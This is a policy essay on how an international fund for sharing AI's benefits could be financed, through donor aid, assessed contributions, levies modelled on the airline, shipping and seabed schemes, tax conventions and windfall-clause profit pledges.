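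The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund gives some idea of what donors have been willing to pay in this field. It opened in 2023 and supports work on AI governance and public digital systems. By March 2026 its donors had committed $8.6 million in total, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). They include Germany, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation, but neither of the two main host states. The proposed AI fund would need about 350 times the amount committed. The comparison is a little unfair, since the UN fund pays for meetings, guidelines and coordination and has never sought billions. Its targets for individual projects in 2026 ranged from $1.5 million to $4 million.

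American politics makes a large contribution from Washington unlikely for now. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But President Trump used the debate to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He objected to control, which a fund for training courses in Malawi would not involve, but a government that distrusts the UN's role in AI still has an easy reason not to finance it.

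Regional development banks may get further than the UN fund, which has no programme to implement. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries (Whitehead 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). However, the initiative aims to "mobilise" its money, which in development finance usually covers loans and private investment as well as grants. A bank can mobilise a billion dollars for data centres that charge for their services and repay their lenders. These may be a good use of capital in Nairobi but of little use in a country where nobody could pay the fees. Until the initiative's backers publish who has promised what, and how much has arrived, its ambitions should be counted as announcements, as should the $60 billion that African leaders proposed in 2025.

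### Whether growth will make donors generous

The hopeful argument about future giving is that if AI makes rich countries much richer, they can give more without raising tax rates or giving a larger share of their income. If AI doubled the real income of today's donors and they kept giving 0.26% of it, aid would rise to about $350 billion a year at today's prices. The extra $174 billion would cover more than half the estimated cost of nearly ending extreme poverty.

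The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the share of income that donors give stays constant, and recently that share has changed much more than income has. It fell from 0.34% in 2024 to 0.26% in 2025, and donors' economies would have had to grow by about 31% to keep aid level. The OECD projects that aid will be 9.9% lower by 2028, whereas it would be 4.4% higher if donors held their 2025 shares. It concludes that the cuts "reflect policy choices". To offset them, donors' combined income would have to grow by about 5% a year until 2028, more than three times the rate that the projection assumes.

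Figures from the OECD for GDP growth and aid since 2020 show how loosely the two have been connected.

| Year | GDP growth | Change in aid |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −4.1% | +4.0% |
| 2021 | +6.3% | +8.1% |
| 2022 | +3.3% | +16.8% |
| 2023 | +1.8% | +1.0% |
| 2024 | +1.8% | −6.1% |
| 2025 | +1.7% | −23.1% |

Donors gave more in 2020 while their economies were shrinking, and far less in 2025 while their economies were growing at about the same rate as in 2023. The standard deviation of yearly changes in aid was four times that of yearly changes in GDP. Six years that include a pandemic and a war can't establish a general rule, but they do show that economic growth doesn't guarantee the share of income governments give.

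Very fast growth could still prove the hopeful argument right. If AI doubled donors' income within ten years, even the projected 0.21% of it would yield about $280 billion. But governments give out of their budgets, and if most of the new income goes to companies that pay little tax, governments may still be short of money in a booming economy. The pressures the OECD identifies behind the current cuts, such as deficits and defence spending, could also outlast a boom, and an AI arms race would add to defence spending.

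Some new donors are appearing. Twelve countries outside the OECD's committee reported $13.3 billion in aid in 2025, up 4.5%. The United Arab Emirates increased its aid by 55.5% and Qatar by 23.4%. Both have money to invest in AI and reasons to want influence over it. But the whole group's aid rose by well under $1 billion, while traditional donors' aid fell by $50 billion, according to Focus 2030's *Historic drop in Official Development Assistance in 2025* (2026).

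### What donors want in return

The pessimistic argument is that governments give aid because they get something for it, and will give less when recipients have less to offer. Aid did fall for three years in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed and Western governments no longer had to outbid Moscow for the loyalty of poor countries. But several donors were also trying to reduce their deficits then, so the timing doesn't prove that the end of the rivalry caused the fall.

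Research on who receives aid gives the argument more support. *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (Alesina and Dollar, 2000) compared the aid countries received with their poverty, policies, colonial history and UN voting, and concluded that political and strategic considerations mattered as much as the recipients' needs and policies. Former colonies and diplomatic allies received substantial aid even when they were badly governed. The pattern varied between donors, and the Nordic countries responded more to poverty and good institutions. Three of the four countries that still exceed the 0.7% target are Nordic, which suggests that donors with less strategic motives may also give more steadily, though the sample is tiny.

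A comparison between countries can mislead, because allies may differ from other countries in ways the data do not capture. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) avoids this problem by comparing the aid that countries received on and off the Council. Ten of the Council's 15 seats rotate among UN members for two-year terms, and a country may not serve two terms in a row. Joining the Council makes a country's vote more valuable without making its people any poorer. Kuziemko and Werker found that American aid rose by 59% during a term and UN aid by 8%. The increase was larger in years of important diplomatic events and disappeared soon after the country left.

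This is close to a direct test of the pessimists' claim, and it partly supports them. The extra money stopped when a country lost its vote. But since the increase was 59%, nearly two-thirds of what a country received during its term would have come without the seat, for other reasons.

Aid to Ukraine shows that donors may cut payments even when they have a strong strategic motive to give. They increased this aid from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023. In 2025 the European Union's institutions raised their support again, mostly through loans, and Ukraine received $44.9 billion, more than all the least developed countries combined. But the United States cut its aid to Ukraine by 91% that year, while 23 other donors increased theirs. A new administration had judged American interests differently, although the war continued and Ukraine had as much to offer as before. A recipient that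 relies on being useful to a donor therefore risks losing aid after an election in the donor country, as well as if its own usefulness declines.

A shared danger does not guarantee support either. Tuberculosis crosses borders, so rich countries have a selfish reason to treat it abroad. Yet the OECD projects that aid for tuberculosis control could fall by as much as 57% between 2024 and 2026, and aid for malaria control by 60%. Governments may likewise fail to fund AI safety abroad, even though accidents and attacks can spread to their own countries.

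Donors' interest in recipients might fade faster with AI than it did with ordinary aid. Dennis and colleagues suggest that host states could share benefits to win help with enforcing export controls or protecting intellectual property. Both kinds of help are valuable only for a time. A country's help in keeping chips from a rival, for example, loses its value once the rival makes good chips of its own. Access to customers may stay valuable longer, because a company that sells AI services in Brazil will presumably want to go on selling them. That gives host states a lasting reason to pay for electricity, internet connections and training, which create customers, but not for cash support to people who will never buy much.

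The changing mix of aid supports the same conclusion. Grants between governments fell by 29.1% in 2025, while aid through investments in private companies grew by 13.1% from a small base of 2.6% of the total. The DAC-CSO Reference Group's *Rich countries slash development aid in a short-sighted move*, a statement by campaigners, complains that donors have "repurposed" aid as well as cutting it. The campaigners are not neutral, since they want larger aid budgets, but the figures are consistent with their complaint.

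Unsteady payments do harm even when the long-run average doesn't fall. Kharas (2008), in *Measuring the Cost of Aid Volatility*, found that aid was about five times as volatile as GDP for the average recipient. Using methods from finance, he estimated that this volatility reduced the aid's value by 15% to 20%. Governments that can't predict their income start projects they have to abandon, or hold back money they could have used. The countries that depend most on aid are least able to adjust. Foreign sources pay for about 60% of health spending in Malawi, and the OECD projects that bilateral health aid to the country will fall by half between 2024 and 2026.

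### Telling a durable pledge from a weak one

A good first indication is whether a government has promised the money, appropriated it or paid it. Money already in a fund's account deserves more weight than an appropriation, and an appropriation deserves more than a minister's speech. Even money set aside by law may not be spent. *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the US Congress allocated more than $600 million for family planning abroad, but that the Trump administration has indicated it does not want to fund such programmes.

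A multi-year pledge gives some protection against a change of government. In 2025 donors cut their core payments to UN bodies by 27%, the largest cut on record, yet core support rose by 6.4% for the World Bank and by 11.9% for regional development banks. The OECD attributes the difference to earlier multi-year replenishments, which donors were still paying in instalments. The protection ends when the replenishment period does, and the OECD projects cuts to all these institutions in 2026. The designers of a benefit-sharing fund could at least arrange for donors' commitments to expire in different years, so that one politically bad year does not put the whole budget at risk.

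Pledges are more credible when they are legally binding. Gavi's vaccine bonds, which are backed by donors' binding long-term pledges, nearly doubled the alliance's funding in its first five years by turning future payments into cash, according to the United Nations. The bonds also provide a way to test pledges without relying on opinions about donors' sincerity. Investors will lend against a pledge at a low interest rate only if they expect the donor to honour it, so a pledge that nobody will lend against is probably weak. The test is imperfect because a government may repay bondholders to protect its credit rating and still refuse to make new pledges.

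Another test is whether a pledge adds to the donor's total giving. In September 2026 the United Kingdom promised $337.8 million for reproductive health, most of it for contraceptives and maternal medicines. The UN Population Fund called it the year's largest government investment in such supplies. But the UK had cut its total aid by 10.8% the year before. When an aid budget is shrinking, the money for a new pledge may have come from another programme, and the next minister can move it again. An AI fund that attracted money this way might give poorer countries more computing power by taking money from programmes that pay for nurses.

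Dependence on one donor is easy to measure, but it is often overlooked while the money is flowing. The United States provides most of the aid to the Marshall Islands and Micronesia, and Australia or New Zealand provides most of the aid to Tonga and Tuvalu. If one government provides 60% of a scheme's income, the scheme is only as secure as that government's next budget, however many other countries take part. Adding donors helps most when their politics and economies differ. The five largest donors gave 60.8% of the committee's aid in 2025, and all five cut their aid that year.

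The UN's proposed AI fund has no pledges yet, so it has none of these features. It would rely on voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropists, the kind of money that has proved easiest to withdraw. The report that proposed it also mentions bonds modelled on Gavi's, which would need only a few reliable donors to start. If Norway, Sweden and a Gulf state each signed a binding ten-year pledge of $50 million a year, together they would commit $1.5 billion, half of Guterres's target. A recipient could plan around that more safely than around a much larger sum that depended on the outcome of the next American election.

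## Raising money by assessed contributions and international levies

Even a ten-year pledge starts with a government choosing to give. Assessed contributions and levies make payment the default. An assessed contribution is a membership fee that every member of an organisation owes under an agreed formula. A levy is a charge on a particular activity, such as flying, with the revenue earmarked for a fund. States must still agree to the formula or the charge first, but after that a government has to act to stop paying.

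### Dividing the bill

The United Nations charges its members according to their ability to pay. It starts from each country's share of world income, averaged over several years, and gives a discount to countries with low income per person or heavy foreign debt. No member pays less than 0.001% of the regular budget or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%. If the same scale financed a $10 billion AI fund, a least developed country would owe between $100,000 and $1 million. The United States would owe $2.2 billion and China, at about 20%, roughly $2 billion, so the two main host states would together supply about 42% of the fund.

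Some specialised bodies set each member's fees by its share of the activity they oversee. Curl cites the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, which bases fees on the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization, which bases them on each member's share of international trade. In both cases the members that gain most from the organisation's work pay most of its costs. However, shipowners can register their vessels almost anywhere, so a member's fleet may include many foreign-owned ships. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are among the IMO's largest contributors, although Greek, Chinese and Japanese companies own many of the ships registered there. The three countries can afford the fees because they charge the owners for registration.

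Charging members by how much they benefit makes sense for an organisation that serves them all in the same way. A benefit-sharing fund would have to charge by how much each country gains from AI, because the states that gain most from the fund itself are the poor ones it pays. There are several ways to measure a country's gains from AI.

Suppose three states have to raise $10 billion a year. Norland has a national income of $20 trillion and is home to the leading AI companies. Sudria has an income of $15 trillion and buys most of its AI from those companies. Cavara has an income of $5 trillion and cheap electricity, so Norland's companies have built many of their data centres there. Norland has 60% of the computing capacity, Sudria 10% and Cavara 30%. Companies based in Norland earn 90% of all AI revenue, but only 45% of that revenue comes from customers in Norland, while 40% comes from Sudria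 and 15% from Cavara.

| Formula | Norland pays | Sudria pays | Cavara pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | $5 billion | $3.75 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Computing capacity within the country | $6 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| AI revenue, by company headquarters | $9 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| AI revenue, by customers' location | $4.5 billion | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |

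Sudria would object to the income formula, under which it would pay almost as much as Norland for a boom that enriches Norland's companies. Charging by customers' location is slightly worse for Sudria, and its bill would grow as its people used more AI. Cavara would object to the computing formula, under which it would pay 0.06% of its national income, twice Norland's rate, for machines whose profits go abroad. It could recover the cost from the companies, as Panama does from shipowners, but they might then build their next data centre elsewhere.

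Norland and Sudria rank the four formulas in opposite order. In a majority vote, Cavara would join Sudria in voting to charge by headquarters, the cheapest option for both. Norland would then owe 90% of the bill, and the fund would lose that share of its income if Norland left. Capping any one country's share, as the UN does, would reduce this risk by making the others pay more. If Norland's share were capped at 60% and the other two split the rest in proportion to their revenue, Sudria's bill would rise from $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion.

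National income also has the practical advantage that governments already measure it. Nobody keeps an official count of AI chips by country, and a simple count would mislead because newer chips do far more work. Companies can book revenue in whichever country suits them. Curl anticipates similar manipulation even in a research body that charged each member by the number of its scientists working there. Under that formula Italy, with 16.1% of CERN's personnel, would pay more than Germany, with 9.3%, despite having a smaller economy. Curl would therefore cap contributions and require hiring by merit. A charge on computing capacity would also give states a reason to hide data centres, which would complicate any effort to track them.

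### Getting members to pay what they owe

Curl proposes five principles for funding an AI organisation. The first is to align each member's bill with what it gains. The second is to be flexible with members that can't pay, as CERN was when it suspended Greece's fees, and to penalise members that refuse. Organisations usually enforce payment by withholding a membership privilege. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) stops giving technical assistance to members in arrears. An AI organisation could cut off a non-paying member's access to computing power, model evaluations or emergency help.

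Such penalties work best against members that need what the organisation provides. A host state with its own data centres wouldn't miss a fund's computing power. The UN has the same problem with its largest contributor, the United States, which ended 2025 owing more than $2 billion in regular dues. A country whose arrears reach two years of dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but the United States would still have its veto in the Security Council. An unpaid assessment is better than a lapsed pledge because it remains a legal debt, but nobody can force the United States to pay it.

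Curl's third principle is that the organisation should be able to perform its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution. Many bodies are far from meeting this standard. The International Organization for Migration, for example, got 95% of its 2024 budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought the World Health Organization was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. Curl thinks an AI organisation would be especially exposed to such pressure, because any decision that seemed to favour either the United States or China would upset the other. To meet the principle, a body that writes reports or sets standards would need only enough assessed money to pay its staff. A benefit-sharing fund would need nearly its whole budget to come from assessments or levies, because its core function is to hand out money.

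The fourth principle is to set formal rules for earmarked gifts. Curl cites three from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: requiring a minimum number of donors for each project, capping the share of a programme that any one donor may finance, and defining in advance which restrictions are acceptable. Under the third rule, a donor might be allowed to limit its gift to vaccines, but not to vaccines made in its own country. The AI equivalent would be to accept money for computing power but refuse money that recipients could spend only with the donor's cloud companies.

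Finally, Curl suggests that the organisation earn some of its own income. The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of standards, and the ITU recovers about a fifth of its budget through publications and filing fees. Curl estimates that compulsory audits of about 45 leading AI companies, at roughly $200,000 each, would raise some $10 million a year. That could support a small secretariat, but it would cover only about 0.1% of a $10 billion yearly budget.

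### Levies on an activity

Revenue from a levy can grow with the activity it taxes, and the levy can be charged to payers other than governments. Four examples show how much it matters whether payment is compulsory.

| Levy | Charge | Compulsory? | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets (Unitaid) | A fixed sum per passenger | Yes, under national law | Over $2.5 billion since 2006 |
| Genetic data (Cali Fund) | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | No | $7,085 by October 2026 |
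| Minerals from the outer continental shelf | 1% of production, rising to 7% | Yes, for parties to the treaty | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
| Shipping emissions | A price per tonne above a limit | Planned to be | Nothing, and not before 2029 |

#### Airline tickets

A few governments, led by France and Brazil, proposed Unitaid, an agency that buys and develops treatments for diseases such as HIV and malaria. To help fund it, France has charged passengers on departing flights since 2006, initially from €1 for an economy seat within Europe to €40 for a business-class seat on a long flight. Several other countries, including Chile and South Korea, introduced similar charges. Airlines collect the money with the fare. The governments needed no global treaty because each taxed departures from its own airports under its own law, and the charge was hard to avoid because airports can't easily move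 to another country.

According to the United Nations, the air-ticket levy has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health. That is about $130 million a year over 19 years, a small but lasting source of money. Governments can also redirect the revenue. France capped the amount it passed on for development, and in March 2025 it raised the charge on an economy ticket within Europe from €2.63 to €7.40, chiefly to reduce its own deficit.

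Supporters want to extend the model. In 2025 a group including France, Spain, Kenya and Barbados promised to work towards taxing premium seats and private jets. The Global Solidarity Levies Task Force urged countries to consider levies on polluting sectors at the UN climate summit in Turkey in November 2026, but the summit ended without an agreement (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026).

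#### Genetic data

The Cali Fund's rationale applies much more directly to AI. Researchers publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in free databases, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. Governments decided at the end of 2024 that companies profiting from this data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into the fund, to conserve nature and support the communities that look after it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that AI companies draw on humanity's accumulated knowledge, which would support a similar charge on them.

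The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. It opened in February 2025 and had collected $7,085 by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix had given $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000. Two other companies had pledged a further $3,571.

Payment to the fund is voluntary, and no country has a law that rewards it. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI points out in the AFP article in The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends the money, and an assurance that payment will settle their obligations everywhere. A contributor is supposed to receive a certificate, but a country with its own rules on genetic resources might not recognise it and could charge the company again.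 The drug industry's federation also objects to the fund's design, arguing that it overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies discover medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund*, describe documents in which the federation lobbied for weaker terms and a "radical rethink".

At the October 2026 biodiversity summit in Armenia, the meeting's president submitted a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. It would keep the rates "indicative" and set up a working group to develop the mechanism before the next summit. The steering committee could make early payments once the fund held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had raised. The draft also reaffirms states' sovereign rights over their natural resources and leaves national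 access rules unchanged. That protects countries that want to charge for their genetic resources, but companies could still face the double payment they complain about.

The Secretary-General's plan for a Global Fund for AI includes a similar voluntary charge. A consortium of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". The United Nations report cites the airline levy as an inspiration, but passengers have to pay that levy, so the Cali Fund is a better guide to what a voluntary charge might raise. The proposed rates are also so low that, even at 0.05%, raising $1 billion a year would require $2 trillion of eligible transactions. If only sales of AI services counted, each $100 billion in sales would raise $50 million at that rate.

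#### Minerals under the sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains two arrangements for sharing mineral wealth. One covers oil, gas and minerals on the part of a country's continental shelf that lies more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The country may exploit these resources, but it owes payments to the International Seabed Authority, which is to distribute them to other parties to the convention, with particular regard for the poorest. The country owes nothing for the first five years of production, then 1% of the value or volume produced in the sixth year. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, where it stays. A field that produced $5 billion of oil a year would owe $50 million in its sixth year and $350 million a year from its twelfth.

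The schedule lets the producer recover its investment before it shares anything, which would also suit AI companies that spend heavily before they earn a profit. But the arrangement is untested. By the end of 2025, more than forty years after states adopted the treaty, no country had made a payment, because nobody was producing oil that far offshore.

The second arrangement covers the deep seabed outside any country's shelf, where the treaty declares the minerals "the common heritage of mankind". Mining companies would pay royalties to the Authority. The original terms also obliged them to sell their mining technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise. The United States refused to sign, largely because of the treaty's deep-seabed provisions. In 1994 other states gave up much of the sharing, including the compulsory technology sales, to bring in the United States, which had the most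 advanced technology, but the US Senate has never approved the treaty. At the end of 2025 the Authority was still negotiating its mining rules, including the royalties, and commercial mining had not begun. By then President Trump had ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters, under a US law of 1980. A company that mined with such a licence would pay the Authority nothing.

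#### Shipping emissions

The IMO came closest to adopting a large compulsory levy. In April 2025 its members approved draft rules, called the Net-Zero Framework, that would set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy it uses. Both limits would tighten every year. A ship that exceeded either limit would have to buy "remedial units", initially at $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser one. The proceeds would go into a fund to reward cleaner fuels and help developing countries. At the time, the levy was forecast to raise about $10 billion a year, the top of Curl's range for an AI benefit-sharing body.

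Pacific island states had wanted a flat charge on every tonne of emissions and regarded the framework as a compromise. The United States wanted no charge. Before the October 2025 vote to adopt the rules, it threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported them, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Saudi Arabia then proposed waiting a year, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49.

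IMO member states met again in London in the first week of December 2026 and postponed the decision a second time. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries supported the two-tier limits and the fund, but opposition from "a handful of countries" prevented agreement. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. MarineLink reports that no charge can now begin before 2029, and that ships would first have to comply in 2030.

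The delegates did approve a weaker text as a basis for further talks in April. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the text's most important change, which would let companies invest in projects to clean up shipping, and keep the returns, instead of paying into the fund. One delegate expected that most of the money would go to profitable projects and that small island states would "be the last to benefit". An AI levy with the same option would let Microsoft count its $1.7 billion investment in Indonesia as a payment, and Niger would probably get nothing.

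Shipping should have been easier to levy than AI. The IMO has regulated ships for decades, every large port can inspect a vessel's papers, and much of the industry wanted one global rule instead of many regional ones. The levy still failed twice because a few powerful states opposed it. But those states were defending their oil exports, and a host state whose own AI companies accepted a levy might have less reason to resist.

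### Why states guard the power to tax

A government needs revenue to exercise any of its other powers. Taxes are also the part of government that voters feel most directly. In a democracy, the people who pay them can vote out the people who set the rate, but they have no such power over an international fund. Even the members of the European Union, which share a market, a court and in most cases a currency, have each kept a veto over common tax rules.

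In draft terms of reference for a global tax convention, the United Nations (2024) tried to state the principle of tax sovereignty fairly, recognising each country's sovereign right to run its own tax system and its responsibility not to undermine other countries' tax bases. Governments can cite this right to defend their digital services taxes, while Washington can object that the taxes undermine the US tax base.

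#### Digital services taxes

Under the traditional rules, a country may tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or factory. A company that sells advertising or AI subscriptions over the internet may have none. Digital services taxes instead charge a percentage of local revenue, often 2% or 3%, whether or not the company has an office in the country. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports that the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, found that roughly half the European members of the OECD had proposed, announced or introduced one. These taxes usually apply only to very large companies, most of which are American.

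In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A year later, he threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax. The tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

The president may lack the legal power to do this immediately. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he imposed under emergency powers, and the law he turned to next allows tariffs of at most 15%, for 150 days. Other trade laws permit higher tariffs after an investigation. But the threat can work even if the law is uncertain. A country that exports $60 billion of goods to the United States and expects $600 million from its digital tax would risk $100 of exports for every $1 of revenue.

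If market countries imposed an AI levy one by one, each would be in that position. They would be safer acting together, since a 100% tariff on forty countries would badly hurt American importers, but the IMO vote showed how well threats can split a majority.

#### The global minimum tax

The OECD brokered an international tax deal in 2021, which the United States rejected in January 2025. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) summarises its two parts as moving some of the profits of the largest multinationals to the countries where their customers are, and setting a minimum tax of 15%. The first part has stalled, but many countries have adopted the minimum tax. If a large company pays less than 15% on its profits in a country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the company's home government can, and if that government doesn't either, other countries where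 the company operates can.

American politicians objected most to the last rule, because it would let foreign governments tax profits that Congress had chosen to tax lightly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision to raise taxes on investors from countries that used the rule. Congress dropped the provision after the other G7 members agreed in June to exempt American companies from the rules that apply across borders. The wider group of countries in the OECD talks accepted the exemption in January 2026. A country can still top up the tax on profits that American companies earn there.

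The American government has tolerated a tax that applies to companies of every nationality and to profits earned in the country that collects it. It has fought charges on profits earned elsewhere, and charges on local revenue that fall almost entirely on American companies. Even a neutrally worded AI levy would be hard to fit into the tolerated category, because nearly all the companies with large AI revenues are American or Chinese. A levy on all large users of computing power, including banks and carmakers, would look less like an attack on one country's leading companies.

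#### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries thought the OECD process had ignored their interests. The African Group of 54 states, led by Nigeria, persuaded the General Assembly to begin work on a UN tax convention. Negotiators are drafting three binding agreements: the convention itself, a protocol on taxing cross-border services, and a protocol on tax disputes (Fabricius, 2026, *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax*). The services protocol matters most for AI because it would cover digital services. The sixth round of talks runs from 30 November to 10 December 2026 in Nairobi. Three more rounds are due in 2027 before the texts go to the General Assembly that September.

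The sums at stake are large compared with any AI fund. Bajpai cites an estimate that tax abuse costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets. If they recovered a quarter of that, they would have more than the $10 billion at the top of Curl's range and could spend it without asking a donor. An early version of the convention, the United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), would have recognised a right to tax wherever value is created, markets are located or revenues arise. On that principle, Brazil could tax part of what OpenAI earns from Brazilians. The revised draft that negotiators published on 16 November left several of the main questions unresolved, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*.

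Sovereignty has become one of the main disputes over the convention's text. At the fifth round, in August 2026, the European Union and others asked for the first article to state explicitly that the convention would respect sovereignty, according to the Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *Updates from the fifth session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*. Opponents replied that this would reopen a settled question and weaken the mandate. In *After Nairobi and ahead of New York* (2026), the Tax Justice Network counted 53 earlier interventions that raised sovereignty, including 15 about taxing very rich individuals and ten about harmful tax practices. The network, which campaigns for a strong convention, accepts that sovereignty is a legitimate concern but thinks states often misuse it to make the convention less ambitious.

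The poorer countries are also defending their sovereignty. A government that loses revenue to tax havens has less control over its own budget, whatever its formal rights. Zambia, speaking for the African Group in Nairobi, proposed that states should have to "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices, rather than only "explore" them as in the draft. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change. At the end of the first week, Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU members, asked for the protocols to be optional, according to the Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025).

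Eight states voted against the terms of reference: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States, the main host state, has announced that it will reject the outcome, and an optional protocol can't oblige it to give up revenue if it refuses to join. The protocol could still help market countries tax AI services by giving them common rules and some political cover.

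Even a successful convention would do little for the poorest countries. A right to tax local sales raises the most money where people buy a lot, so India and Brazil would gain far more than Niger. In low-income countries, where most people are offline, AI companies have few sales to tax. A scheme meant to reach those countries would still need richer countries to collect money and send it abroad.

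### A treaty levy or a national tax

A host state could avoid most of these disputes by taxing its own AI companies and giving the proceeds to an international fund. The airline levy works this way. No foreign government would be taxing the host state's companies, and the tax could start as soon as the state's legislature agreed. But the same legislature can also decide to keep the money, and after a bad budget, voters may well ask why a tax on American companies pays for clinics in Malawi.

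The fund's income would be more secure under a permanent appropriation than an annual one. Congress has to renew an annual appropriation, so the money stops if it does nothing. A permanent appropriation would send a fixed share of the tax to the fund every year until a new law ended the arrangement. Repeal would normally need both chambers and the president's signature, so deadlock would leave the appropriation in place, though a president might still refuse to spend the money.

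If a treaty makes every member charge the same levy rate, a company gains nothing by moving its profits from one member to another, and a government that wants to stop paying has to break or leave the treaty. But the treaty has to be ratified first, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and any important host state can hold it up.

Recipients can use the earlier formula for the value of uncertain payments to choose between a national tax and a treaty levy. Suppose a national tax would supply $10 billion a year, starting next year, with a 10% chance each year that the payments stop for good. At a 4% discount rate, it is worth about $71 billion. A treaty levy of the same size with only a 2% yearly risk is worth $167 billion once states have agreed to it, or $137 billion today if agreement takes five years. Recipients should hold out for the treaty only if they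 think its chance of success is above about 52% (71/137). After the two delays at the IMO and the American rejection of the tax convention, that would be a very optimistic estimate for AI. If a permanent appropriation cut the yearly risk of the national tax to 5%, the treaty would need about an 81% chance of success to justify holding out.

A country can tax an industry before it joins a treaty that would require it to share the revenue. Congress did this in its 1980 law on deep-sea mining, which created a small tax on minerals that American companies brought up from the deep seabed and a trust fund to hold the proceeds. If the United States joined a seabed treaty within ten years, it could use the fund to meet its revenue-sharing obligations. Otherwise, Congress could spend the money on something else. No company mined commercially, so the fund stayed empty and the tax lapsed.

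A host state could do the same for AI by starting a tax now, paying poorer countries from a trust fund in the meantime, and including a clause that replaces the tax with a treaty levy if other host states adopt one. With this clause, the rate could stay low until competitors faced it too, which would address the fear that a country acting alone would handicap its own companies. American legislators would probably want China to adopt its tax before they raised theirs, and Chinese officials could demand the same of the United States.

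## Raising money from AI companies through profit pledges and shares

An AI company can pledge part of its future profits or give away some of its shares without waiting for a legislature or a treaty. Either promise costs least while nobody knows which companies will become enormously rich. The promise matters most years later, once the company has become one of them, and the company could change its mind before then.

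### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known profit pledge. A company signs the contract before it has any serious prospect of extreme profits. The contract sets a profit threshold as a share of world output, so that the threshold rises with the world economy and inflation alone can't trigger a payment. When a year's profits pass the threshold, the company owes a percentage of the excess, at rates that rise in brackets like income tax. It pays a distributor, which spends the money for the benefit of humanity, with particular attention to people AI has harmed.

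The distributor is the least developed part of the plan. O'Keefe and colleagues want one that spends effectively, is accountable for its decisions, seems fair to the public and doesn't discourage companies from signing. Dennis and colleagues suggest a trust, a global oversight body or an independent organisation that specialises in sending money to individuals.

O'Keefe and colleagues offered the brackets below as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level.

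| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of profit in this bracket that the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it never gains by earning less. The 1% bracket raises little money, but it lets a company show that it intends to pay and tests the arrangement before large sums depend on it.

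The chip designer Nvidia is a useful test case because most of its revenue now comes from data centres. It earned $65.3 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would come to $261 billion, so Nvidia would owe 1% of the $141 billion above the threshold. That is $1.4 billion, or about half a percent of its profit. Two years of payments would nearly fill the UN's proposed $3 billion AI fund.

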